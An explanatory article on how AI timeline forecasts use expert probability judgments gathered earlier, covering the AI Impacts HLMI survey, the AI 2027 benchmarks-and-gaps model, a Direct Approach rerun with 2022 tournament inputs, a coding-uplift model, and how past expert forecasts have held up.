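# How AI milestone forecasts use expert probability judgments gathered at an earlier date

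## What an expert probability is and which dates belong to it

An AI milestone forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a defined capability or bring about a defined event. The milestone can be as narrow as coding an online payment site from scratch or as broad as doing every kind of human work. Forecasters usually spread probabilities over future years because the evidence does not support a single date. Experts supply many of these probabilities, often months or years before the forecast that uses them.

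The best-known milestone in surveys of AI researchers is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and judge whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it. Their combined answers put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047. Other respondents in the same survey were asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, and their combined answers put a 50% chance on it by 2116. An expert probability therefore means little without the question that produced it, and it also needs the date on which the expert answered.

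### Why forecasters ask experts

HLMI has not yet arrived, so forecasters have no past frequency from which to calculate its probability. Trends in computing power and test scores help, but forecasters still have to decide what level of either would amount to the milestone. Formal models still involve guesswork. Grace and colleagues list published forecasts based on explicit models, with median years ranging from 2052 to beyond 3000.

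Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends asking researchers anyway in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already guessing at its benefits and harms, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She also calls the results rough estimates and warns against acting on the exact numbers. That caution is warranted, because AI researchers know the technology but may have no particular skill at forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the US research organization RAND, points out that no expert has a track record on this kind of prediction.

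Asking experts for numerical judgments by a set procedure is called expert elicitation, and a few organizations account for most of the estimates in this field:

- AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys authors from leading AI conferences and journals and draws a new sample each time, a design known as a repeated cross-section.
- The Forecasting Research Institute ran a 2022 tournament on existential risks that brought together subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy on short-term questions), and it now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a fixed group that answers new questions every month.
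- The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress with its own timelines forecast, and maintains a successor, the AI Futures Model.
- FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose forecasters contributed estimates to the AI 2027 timelines work.
- SaferAI is a French nonprofit that builds quantitative models of AI risk with expert probabilities among the inputs.

### What an expert supplies

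AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of two kinds of question about timing. Half the respondents say how many years it will be until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the probability that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both versions count from the date of the survey, so "twenty years" written in October 2023 means 2043. A reader who counts from 2026 instead gets 2046, which is three years later than the expert meant.

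Some forecasts need a duration instead, measured from one event to another. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Brendan Halstead adjusted the model's estimate of how long AI would take to go from the automated coder milestone to matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. (The automated coder arrives when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.) Halstead capped the gap at ten, five or two years in some simulations and left it uncapped in others. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations. A duration like this contains no calendar year, so it does not go out of date simply because a year has passed, although the evidence behind it still does.

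Experts also supply growth rates. In the same update, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI assistance currently makes coding at AI companies 2 times as fast, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that a factor of 20 would correspond to the automated coder. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings, or roughly 21 months. Staff surveys at Anthropic had pointed to a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would give 15 months. Kokotajlo chose the slower rate partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. This personal judgment about how far to trust the surveys adds about six months to the forecast, and the 21 months run from the day Kokotajlo made the estimate.

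Many of these numbers are conditional estimates, which hold only if something else is true. The HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 round of LEAP, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's year for it was 2050. Without the assumption, the chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The product is approximate because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. Anyone who reports that experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out the condition and the 20% chance that it won't be met.

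### From three answers to a median year

A cumulative distribution gives, for every year, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers to the HLMI question from people who were given probabilities and asked for the number of years: 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%. If one expert had given all three answers in October 2023, that expert's distribution would put the chance of HLMI at 10% by October 2028, 50% by October 2043 and 90% by October 2073.

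| Year | Probability that HLMI is feasible by then |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2043 | 50% |
| 2073 | 90% |

The probabilities can only rise or stay level, since a milestone that has arrived by 2043 has also arrived by 2073. Subtracting the probability for one year from that for a later year gives the chance that the milestone arrives between them. This expert puts 40% on the years between 2028 and 2043, and 10% on arrival after 2073 or never. The median is the year at which the probability reaches 50%, here 2043. The expert finds arrival before 2043 and arrival after it equally likely, which is different from expecting HLMI in 2043. Two experts with the same median can disagree widely about 2030.

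To combine the answers of many respondents, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves year by year. For HLMI they had 1,714 answers, and the averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047. Respondents did not see the fitted curves, and 2047 is not a typical respondent's answer. The 50% point lay 17 years ahead among people who had been asked for years and 34 years ahead among people who had been asked for probabilities. Adamczewski reanalyzed the same survey using curves that pass exactly through each person's points, taking the median across people instead of the mean, and combining the task and occupation questions, and got a 50% year of 2073. Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is the better choice, so the later date does not correct the earlier one, but the difference shows how much a headline year can depend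 on the analysis.

### Four dates and an age

The elicitation window runs from the first day on which experts' answers were collected to the last. A survey's reported dates can be wider than this window. Grace and colleagues date their survey to 5–24 October 2023, but their appendix shows that only announcements went out on the 5th and the 10th. A pilot group of about 2,000 people received the first invitations to answer on 11 October, and everyone else received theirs on the 15th. The answers therefore date from 11 to 24 October.

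The evidence cutoff is the last date from which an answer could reflect news or results. For one person, it is the day they answered. For a whole survey, it can be no later than the day the survey closed, and for many respondents it is earlier. The spring 2026 round of LEAP was open from 20 April to 11 May. Panelists forecast the longest time horizon an AI would reach at 80% success by the end of 2026. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured in skilled human time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The longest was 1.5 hours when the round opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Only panelists who answered after that could have known of the result, and the median pools their answers with the earlier ones.

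Experts' answers are published later, sometimes more than once, and a publication may discuss evidence newer than the answers it reports. The journal version of the October 2023 survey discusses an AI system's silver-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, nine months after the last respondent finished.

The fourth date is the day of later use, when someone puts the estimate into a new forecast or relies on it in a report. Age at use is the time from elicitation to that day:

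age at use = date of use − date of elicitation

When the response window lasts more than a day, the examples here count age from its last day, which gives the lowest defensible age. This choice makes little difference for a two-week window but would matter more for the 2022 AI Impacts survey, which was open from 12 June to 3 August. The formula does not use publication dates, because publishing an answer later does not change what the expert knew when giving it.

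### The October 2023 survey, from answer to citation

| Step | Date | Age of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey closes | 24 October 2023 | 0 |
| Preprint appears | January 2024 | 2 to 3 months |
| Journal version appears | October 2025 | about 24 months |
| RAND team drafts its report | October to December 2025 | about 24 to 26 months |
| RAND report appears | 24 March 2026 | 29 months |
| A reader takes the figure from RAND | early December 2026 | more than 37 months |

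The day of the RAND report's release comes from an index entry, ThinkTankWeekly's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

The same survey answers have circulated under several different years. The survey's web page, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives the October dates in its text but has a publication date of 17 August 2023, almost two months before anyone answered. People who cite the preprint write 2024, and people who cite the journal write 2025. AlexChalk (2025) used the 2024 date in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, while asking for other surveys from 2024 or 2025 and setting aside two older ones as "a few years old".

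In the summary of their report, Sarma and colleagues cite the journal publication of the survey, "Grace et al., 2025". They call it the "most recent (as of this writing in early 2026) large-scale expert survey" and give its median of 2047 for HLMI. The citation is correct by the usual rules, but a reader who dates the answers by it will think they were about five months old when they were 29 months old. The same sentence mentions a 13-year shift from a survey "just one year earlier", which such a reader would place in 2024, though it took place in the summer of 2022. The two-year error matters because one further round of the survey had just moved the median by 13 years. It matters especially in this report, whose introduction describes frontier models released in November and December 2025 and in February 2026, none of which the survey's respondents had seen.

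RAND gives the survey's date, but not in the main text of the summary. A footnote to the summary refers to "the 2023 median" for full automation of labor, and the methods chapter attributes the HLMI result to "a 2023 survey of AI researchers". Readers who reach these passages can work out how old the results are. Adding "conducted in October 2023" to the summary's main text would have been enough to date them there.

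RAND's phrase "most recent" also needs qualifying, because it covers only published results. Grace's FAQ lists a later AI Impacts survey, run in 2024, with results still to come.

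## How an earlier estimate enters a forecasting model

The RAND report repeated a survey median unchanged, but forecasting models add an expert's number to others, multiply it or project it forward, and the resulting date doesn't show when the expert answered. A model input is a number or distribution that a model takes as given. The models below are simple enough to work through largely by hand, so a reader can trace an input's date through the calculation. They come from the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a rerun of Epoch AI's Direct Approach model with forecasts made in 2022, and the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update.

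### From a saturated benchmark to a superhuman coder

The *AI 2027* forecast of April 2025 estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. They built two models, and Lifland gives more weight to the one called "benchmarks and gaps".

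The calculation starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has scored people and AI systems. The best AI score in April 2025 was about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic treat 1.5 as saturation, which is roughly what they think the best human would average with eight hours per task. An S-shaped curve fitted to past record scores reaches 1.5 in 2026. Lifland and FutureSearch give an 80% range of September 2025 to January 2031 for when AI will reach that score, while Jurkovic's range ends in November 2026.

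An AI at that level could not yet replace the engineers. RE-Bench tasks are short and self-contained, and each has a scoring function that lets the AI check its own work. The authors therefore list seven gaps between saturation and a superhuman coder, and define a milestone for each, strictly harder than the one before. The forecasters then estimated how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 rate of AI progress. The table gives their medians, with 80% ranges in parentheses. The FutureSearch column combines the answers of two forecasters.

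| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: tasks that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity: very large codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops: vague goals, no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Parallel projects: several interacting codebases | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
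| Specialization: the company's own projects | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Anything else | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time horizon gap is partly calculated from other estimates. Lifland's middle values for the 80% time horizon are about 2.7 hours at saturation and about 89 hours at the milestone, a difference of five doublings. At three months per doubling, that takes 15 months. The simulation varies all of these numbers and allows later doublings to become faster or slower, and its median is 18 months.

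Most of the other entries are judgments, some combined with simple arithmetic. For feedback loops, Lifland guessed that removing automatic scoring would add 1 to 18 months, multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is even harder to evaluate, and kept 10% to 50% of the result because earlier milestones would already have covered the rest. OpenAI's model o3-mini combined the three ranges into 0.8 to 45 months, which Lifland accepted as roughly right. If each range is an 80% interval like those elsewhere in the model, the product is closer to 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of about 4 instead of the 6 in the table. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but readers could not tell from the table alone how the 6 was derived.

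### Why the medians do not add up

For every gap except the time horizon, the model uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. This distribution is symmetrical in ratios, so a gap with a median of 3 months and a range of 0.5 to 18 months is as likely to last more than six times the median as less than a sixth of it. The median is the square root of the product of the two ends of the range: √(0.5 × 18) = 3. The average is much higher, at about 8 months, because the very long outcomes raise it.

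Because of this skew, the last row of the table is only a guide. Suppose two gaps each take 1, 3 or 9 months with equal probability, independently of each other. Each has a median of 3, so the medians sum to 6. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18 months, and their median is 10. If the two gaps were always the same length, the totals would be 2, 6 and 18, and the median would be 6. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7, because if one capability proves hard, the others probably will too. Their model therefore falls between the two cases, so Lifland's median total should be somewhat more than 42.5 months. The model estimates the total by drawing a length for every gap, adding the lengths and repeating this many times.

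Scenario writers face a similar problem. A comment in *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* points out that someone who repeatedly asks what is most likely to happen next, and chains the answers together, will arrive at a date earlier than the most likely date for the whole sequence.

### The speed-up correction

The model then converts months of 2024 progress into calendar months. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to accelerate AI research, so that a month's worth of 2024 progress would later take less than a calendar month. They attributed half of 2024's progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and applied the acceleration to the algorithmic half. In their median estimates, a superhuman coder speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 8.5 (Lifland) or 5.5 (Jurkovic). This factor rises toward the estimated value as the simulated AI crosses the gaps.

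The part of the speed-up multiplier above 1 was meant to grow exponentially. With a starting multiplier of 1.1 and a final one of 8.5, the halfway value should be 1 + 0.1 × √75, or 1.87. The code instead made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which gives 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1), or 3.06. If computing power were still growing at its 2024 pace, overall progress at that point would run at 2.0 times the 2024 rate instead of 1.4. The model's developers, who disclosed the bug in December 2025, say it made the published median about nine months too early, although no expert had misjudged a gap. Nine months is longer than Lifland's median for any gap except the time horizon. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced this model, puts full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor did, largely because it assumes smaller speed-ups before then.

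Finally, the model assumes that computing power and human research effort grow more slowly from about 2028 or 2029, and it subtracts between a week and six months because companies have better systems internally than they have released. The resulting median is December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and January 2032 for FutureSearch. All three moved their overall forecasts later, to 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively, to allow for factors outside the model.

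Lifland and FutureSearch started from the same saturation range, so the three-year difference between their results comes mainly from their estimates of the gaps. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch names feedback loops as the biggest disagreement. He argues that if a software task takes a person six months, researchers will struggle to produce training data for it, or check an AI's answers, in much less time. FutureSearch also expected the cost of running a model of given ability to fall about tenfold a year, while its co-authors used a measured trend of about fiftyfold. Nobody could settle either question in April 2025, and the model only calculates the date that follows from each answer.

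### What a month meant in 2024

In the gap table, "three months" means as much progress as AI made in three months of 2024. This unit separates the size of a gap from the speed at which developers cross it, but forecasters have to convert the numbers before using them in a later forecast.

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an assessment METR published in November 2026 found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That baseline only roughly matches calendar year 2024, but it is close enough to show the size of the conversion. At twice the old rate, 42.5 months of 2024 progress take about 21 calendar months. They take about 33 months at 1.3 times the old rate and 14 at 3 times.

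Applying the model's original speed-up after this conversion would count part of the acceleration twice. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, so a measured current rate already includes much of what the speed-up was meant to add. A similar mistake can happen when a forecaster asks experts for a new estimate. An expert who answers "three months" in late 2026 without further instructions probably means months at today's speed, which would be about six in the old unit. Adding that answer to the 2025 estimates for the other gaps would mix the two units and give a total with no definite meaning.

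### The Direct Approach with forecasts from 2022

Unlike the forecasters in the first model, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament did not know that their answers would be used in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did not release the model until May 2023. For each year, the model gives the probability that transformative AI has arrived, where "transformative" means performing at human level on a task important enough to transform the economy. It uses scaling laws (the regular relation between an AI model's training computation and its performance) to estimate how much computation this would take. It then projects how much will be available, based on spending on the largest training run, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms.

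Rose Hadshar and the institute replaced Epoch's values for spending and algorithms with the tournament's and kept the rest. The 169 participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so their forecasts were at least six months old when the model appeared.

| | Epoch's defaults | Tournament experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (powers of ten per year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.09–0.2 |
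| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Yearly growth in that spending | 34%–91.4% | 5.7%–19.5% | 6.4%–11% |
| **Median arrival of transformative AI** | **2036** | **2052** | **2065** |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 74% | 66% |

The results are averages of five runs because the model's output varies slightly between runs. Hadshar's post gives Epoch's default for algorithmic progress as 0.21–0.65 in two places and as 0.35–0.75 in another, so the first cell is uncertain. "Experts" here means all tournament participants who were not superforecasters. About a third of the experts who answered these questions specialized in neither AI nor existential risk in general.

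At the midpoint of each range, spending and algorithms together multiply effective computation by about 4.3 a year with Epoch's values, 1.7 with the experts' and 1.5 with the superforecasters'. These differences are enough to move the median by 16 years with the experts' values and 29 years with the superforecasters'. Hadshar found that growth in spending accounted for the largest part of the difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

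Participants had forecast the cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, not a growth rate for spending, so Hadshar calculated the yearly growth that would connect the 2024 and 2050 answers. Hadshar then used the median 2024 forecast as the figure for spending in 2023. For algorithms, participants had forecast how much more efficient training on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, would become. Some forecasts were low because the forecasters doubted that anyone would keep working on that measure. One team noted that the measure's public leaderboard seemed to have received no submissions. This is a reasonable argument about ImageNet, but it is weak evidence of how fast language models would improve, and language models mattered most for the result. Another team noted that efficiency on the benchmark had been doubling every 16 months, or 0.23 powers of ten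 a year. Continuing that trend gives the top of the experts' range, which is near the bottom of Epoch's range.

The reasons participants gave for low spending forecasts more clearly reflect when they were written. Participants wrote that the cost of the largest training runs had been stuck around $10 million for several years, that the "days of 'easy money' may be over", and that Meta and Google were cutting back. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a month after the forecasts closed. Epoch also drew on research that did not exist when the tournament ended. Hadshar could not say how much of the disagreement came from this newer research, differently worded questions or different expectations. The 29-year gap between 2036 and 2065 therefore does not measure how much more cautious superforecasters are than Epoch.

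The superforecasters did not themselves forecast 2065. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the Direct Approach with their inputs gives 53%. For experts the figures were 16% and 65%. The survey defined transformative AI by growth in the world economy of more than 15% in a year, which is probably a higher bar than Epoch's, but the gap is too large to attribute to wording with any confidence. The result also depends heavily on the model's other assumptions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that an older model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a median of about 2080 when some of its inputs come from superforecasters' answers in the same tournament. Cotra's own median was 2040. A careful citation would name the model along with the forecasters and give October 2022 as the date of their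 answers.

### Coding uplift in three numbers

The AI Futures Project's simple model of August 2026 needs only three inputs. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that can sensibly double is the excess over 1. Write U₀ for the uplift on the date t₀, D for the doubling time of the excess and U* for the uplift at which the automated coder arrives. After a time t, the excess is (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to U* − 1 and solving for t gives the arrival date:

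date = t₀ + D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

With Kokotajlo's values of 2x, 5 months and 20x, the second term is the 21 months calculated earlier. Twenty-one months from the post's date, 16 August 2026, is May 2028, the month given in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*.

The project had previously extrapolated time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that one parameter of that method, which controls how much easier each doubling gets than the last, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It suggested that even rough estimates of uplift would narrow the range. The table below shows the effect of changing one of Kokotajlo's values at a time.

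| Change | Months to the automated coder |
|---|---|
| None (2x, 5 months, 20x) | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 33 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| Automated coder needs 32x | 25 |

These alternatives all come from the update. The 32x is the median in the project's full model, and Kokotajlo expects the true figure to be a little lower. The 1.2x is the top of the range from a METR study that METR thinks understated uplift, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4x is the geometric mean from a survey of Anthropic staff in April 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* expresses doubt about that figure in its title. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgment between them.

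The staff surveys are also the evidence for the doubling time, but the comparison between them is rough. The earlier survey, from September 2025, gave a median of 1.25x among people chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool. A rise from 1.25x to 4x in seven months means that the excess over 1x doubled every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the 4x was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. That correction does not account for the surveys' use of different groups and different kinds of average.

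Coding uplift also differs from the overall pace of AI progress, because an engineer who works twice as fast still waits for experiments to finish and for computing power to become available. One guess from Redwood is that research labor would have to run about five times as fast to double overall progress. METR's doubled pace of progress is therefore different from the 2x here, and would be far more surprising if it came from a 2x coding uplift alone.

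### When an old uplift figure passes for today's

Suppose the 2x uplift was measured in mid-March 2026 but someone used it in mid-August as if it were new. The correct calculation starts in March and reaches the automated coder 21 months later, in December 2027. The mistaken one starts in August and gives May 2028, five months too late. If uplift kept growing at the stated rate after the measurement, the error equals the measurement's age for any values of D, U₀ and U*, because t₀ enters the formula only by addition.

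The remedy is either to keep March as the starting date or to roll the figure forward. For a measurement of age a, today's uplift is:

U(today) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(a/D)

With a = 5 and D = 5, the excess doubles from 1 to 2, so the uplift becomes 3x. The remaining wait is 5 × log₂(19/2), or just over 16 months from August, so the forecast date is again December 2027. It is easy to double the whole uplift by mistake, which gives 4x and a wait of 13 months, about three months too short.

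The actual 2x estimate has no single date. Kokotajlo gave it as the value for August, but the METR study dates from February and the staff survey from April. If the estimate describes mid-April instead, the forecast moves four months earlier, to January 2028. Rolling the estimate forward can't settle which date it describes, and the result is only accurate if the doubling time is right. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, a 2x from March becomes 3.7x by August instead of 3x.

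A new measurement of U₀ would be better, but it has to compare people working with AI to people working without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, compares two Anthropic models instead. People had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random by METR. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8. This figure can't be used directly as U₀ because it leaves out the speed-up from Opus 4.6 itself. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be unaided, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast (1.5 × 1.8) on this task, and 2.7 could serve as U₀.

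### Levels, rates and thresholds

Every input to these models is a level, a rate, or a threshold. A level is the value of a quantity on a given date, a rate is how fast that quantity changes, and a threshold is the value at which the milestone is reached.

| Model | Level | Rate | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and gaps | Best RE-Bench score, about 0.6 | Progress per month in 2024 | Abilities of a superhuman coder |
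| Direct Approach | Cost of the largest training run | Growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency | Computation needed for transformative AI |
| Coding uplift | 2x | Excess doubles every 5 months | 20x |

Levels go out of date fastest, but the error is easy to correct if the date is known. Treating an old level as current delays the forecast by the level's age. A level that is wrong for some other reason shifts the forecast more when growth is slow. Epoch's $60 million is 1.7 times the superforecasters' $35 million. Leaving cheaper hardware aside, the model closes that gap in about four months at Epoch's middle rates of growth and in about 15 months at the superforecasters'.

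A rate can stay correct for years if the trend holds, but if the trend breaks, the forecast error grows with the distance left to the milestone. Kokotajlo's forecast has 4.25 doublings left, so each month of error in the doubling time moves the date by 4.25 months. Using a wrong rate to update an earlier estimate of a level also makes the updated level wrong. Rates can fail quickly. The most aggressive of the project's August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment that it was. All of the forecasters now expect a more demanding milestone, an AI that outperforms a company's human researchers, to arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, so the May 2028 date for the automated coder no longer represents their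 view.

The definition of a milestone fixes its threshold, but people's estimates of where that threshold lies can change. How much a new estimate shifts the forecast depends on the scale used to measure the threshold. Raising the automated coder's threshold from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by less than four months. The uncertainty is far larger for thresholds measured as time horizons. In 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the time horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks ran from one month to 1,200 years. The ends of that range are about 14 doublings apart, which is more than five years at the 4.5 months per doubling that Lifland then assumed.

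All three kinds feed into a single date, so readers can't tell from the date alone which of them a forecaster has changed. In the three months before the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A higher level, a faster rate or a lower threshold could each have caused such a shift.

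Each duration in the gap table depends on both the capability level required and the rate of progress toward it, so a later user has to separate the two to update the rate. Lifland's reasoning for engineering complexity gives enough detail to do this. Lifland estimated that large codebases would require about two more doublings in the amount of code an AI can handle, at three months each, then halved the resulting six months because the other difficulties would not be growing at the same time. If a doubling now takes two months, the same reasoning gives two months instead of three. FutureSearch estimated 11 months for the same gap and gave reasons for expecting difficulty but no number of doublings, so updating that estimate would mean asking the forecasters again.

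## How earlier estimates have held up

Nobody can check the gap estimates behind *AI 2027* until AI crosses the gaps, but many shorter-term forecasts, such as predictions of benchmark scores a year or two ahead, can now be compared with actual results. The main sets of these forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a public survey about 2025 and the LEAP panel. The tournament and panel forecasts of AI benchmarks were mostly too low. The 2025 survey forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue.

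### The 2022 tournament after three years

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

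| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The Olympiad forecasts were almost 33 months old when AI systems reached gold-medal level. One unlikely result would be weak evidence against the forecasters, since events with a 9% chance should happen 9% of the time, but four together are stronger evidence. The four results were not independent, because better language models raise scores on all of these tests. If they had been independent, their joint probability would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in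 500 on the experts'. At the other extreme, if the same progress caused all four, the joint probability could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters look too pessimistic either way, while the evidence that the experts were too pessimistic is weaker.

Earlier benchmark forecasts were also too low. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year the machine learning researchers were better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities more closely matched how often things happened, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

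Tournament participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in hydrogen production and carbon capture. Experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A general reluctance to predict change would not produce errors in both directions, so the low AI forecasts need an explanation specific to AI, and a correction for them should not carry over to other subjects.

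Across all 38 questions, the institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This overall comparison is little help in choosing between superforecasters and experts for an AI forecast, because the experts gave the four AI results about two and a half times as much probability on average as the superforecasters did.

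Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still didn't beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. They might not have predicted the AI scores, but they provide a minimum standard for expert estimates. A model builder who uses an expert estimate in place of a trend should be able to identify information the expert had that isn't reflected in the trend.

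### A survey about 2025

AI Digest asked people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counted 421 respondents, mostly recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, while the AI Impacts respondents' combined forecast was 2047. Most of AI Digest's respondents already expected fast progress, so their results are little evidence of how AI researchers in general would have done.

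The last column of the table covers respondents who also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Question | Value given to forecasters | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
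| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38%–0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

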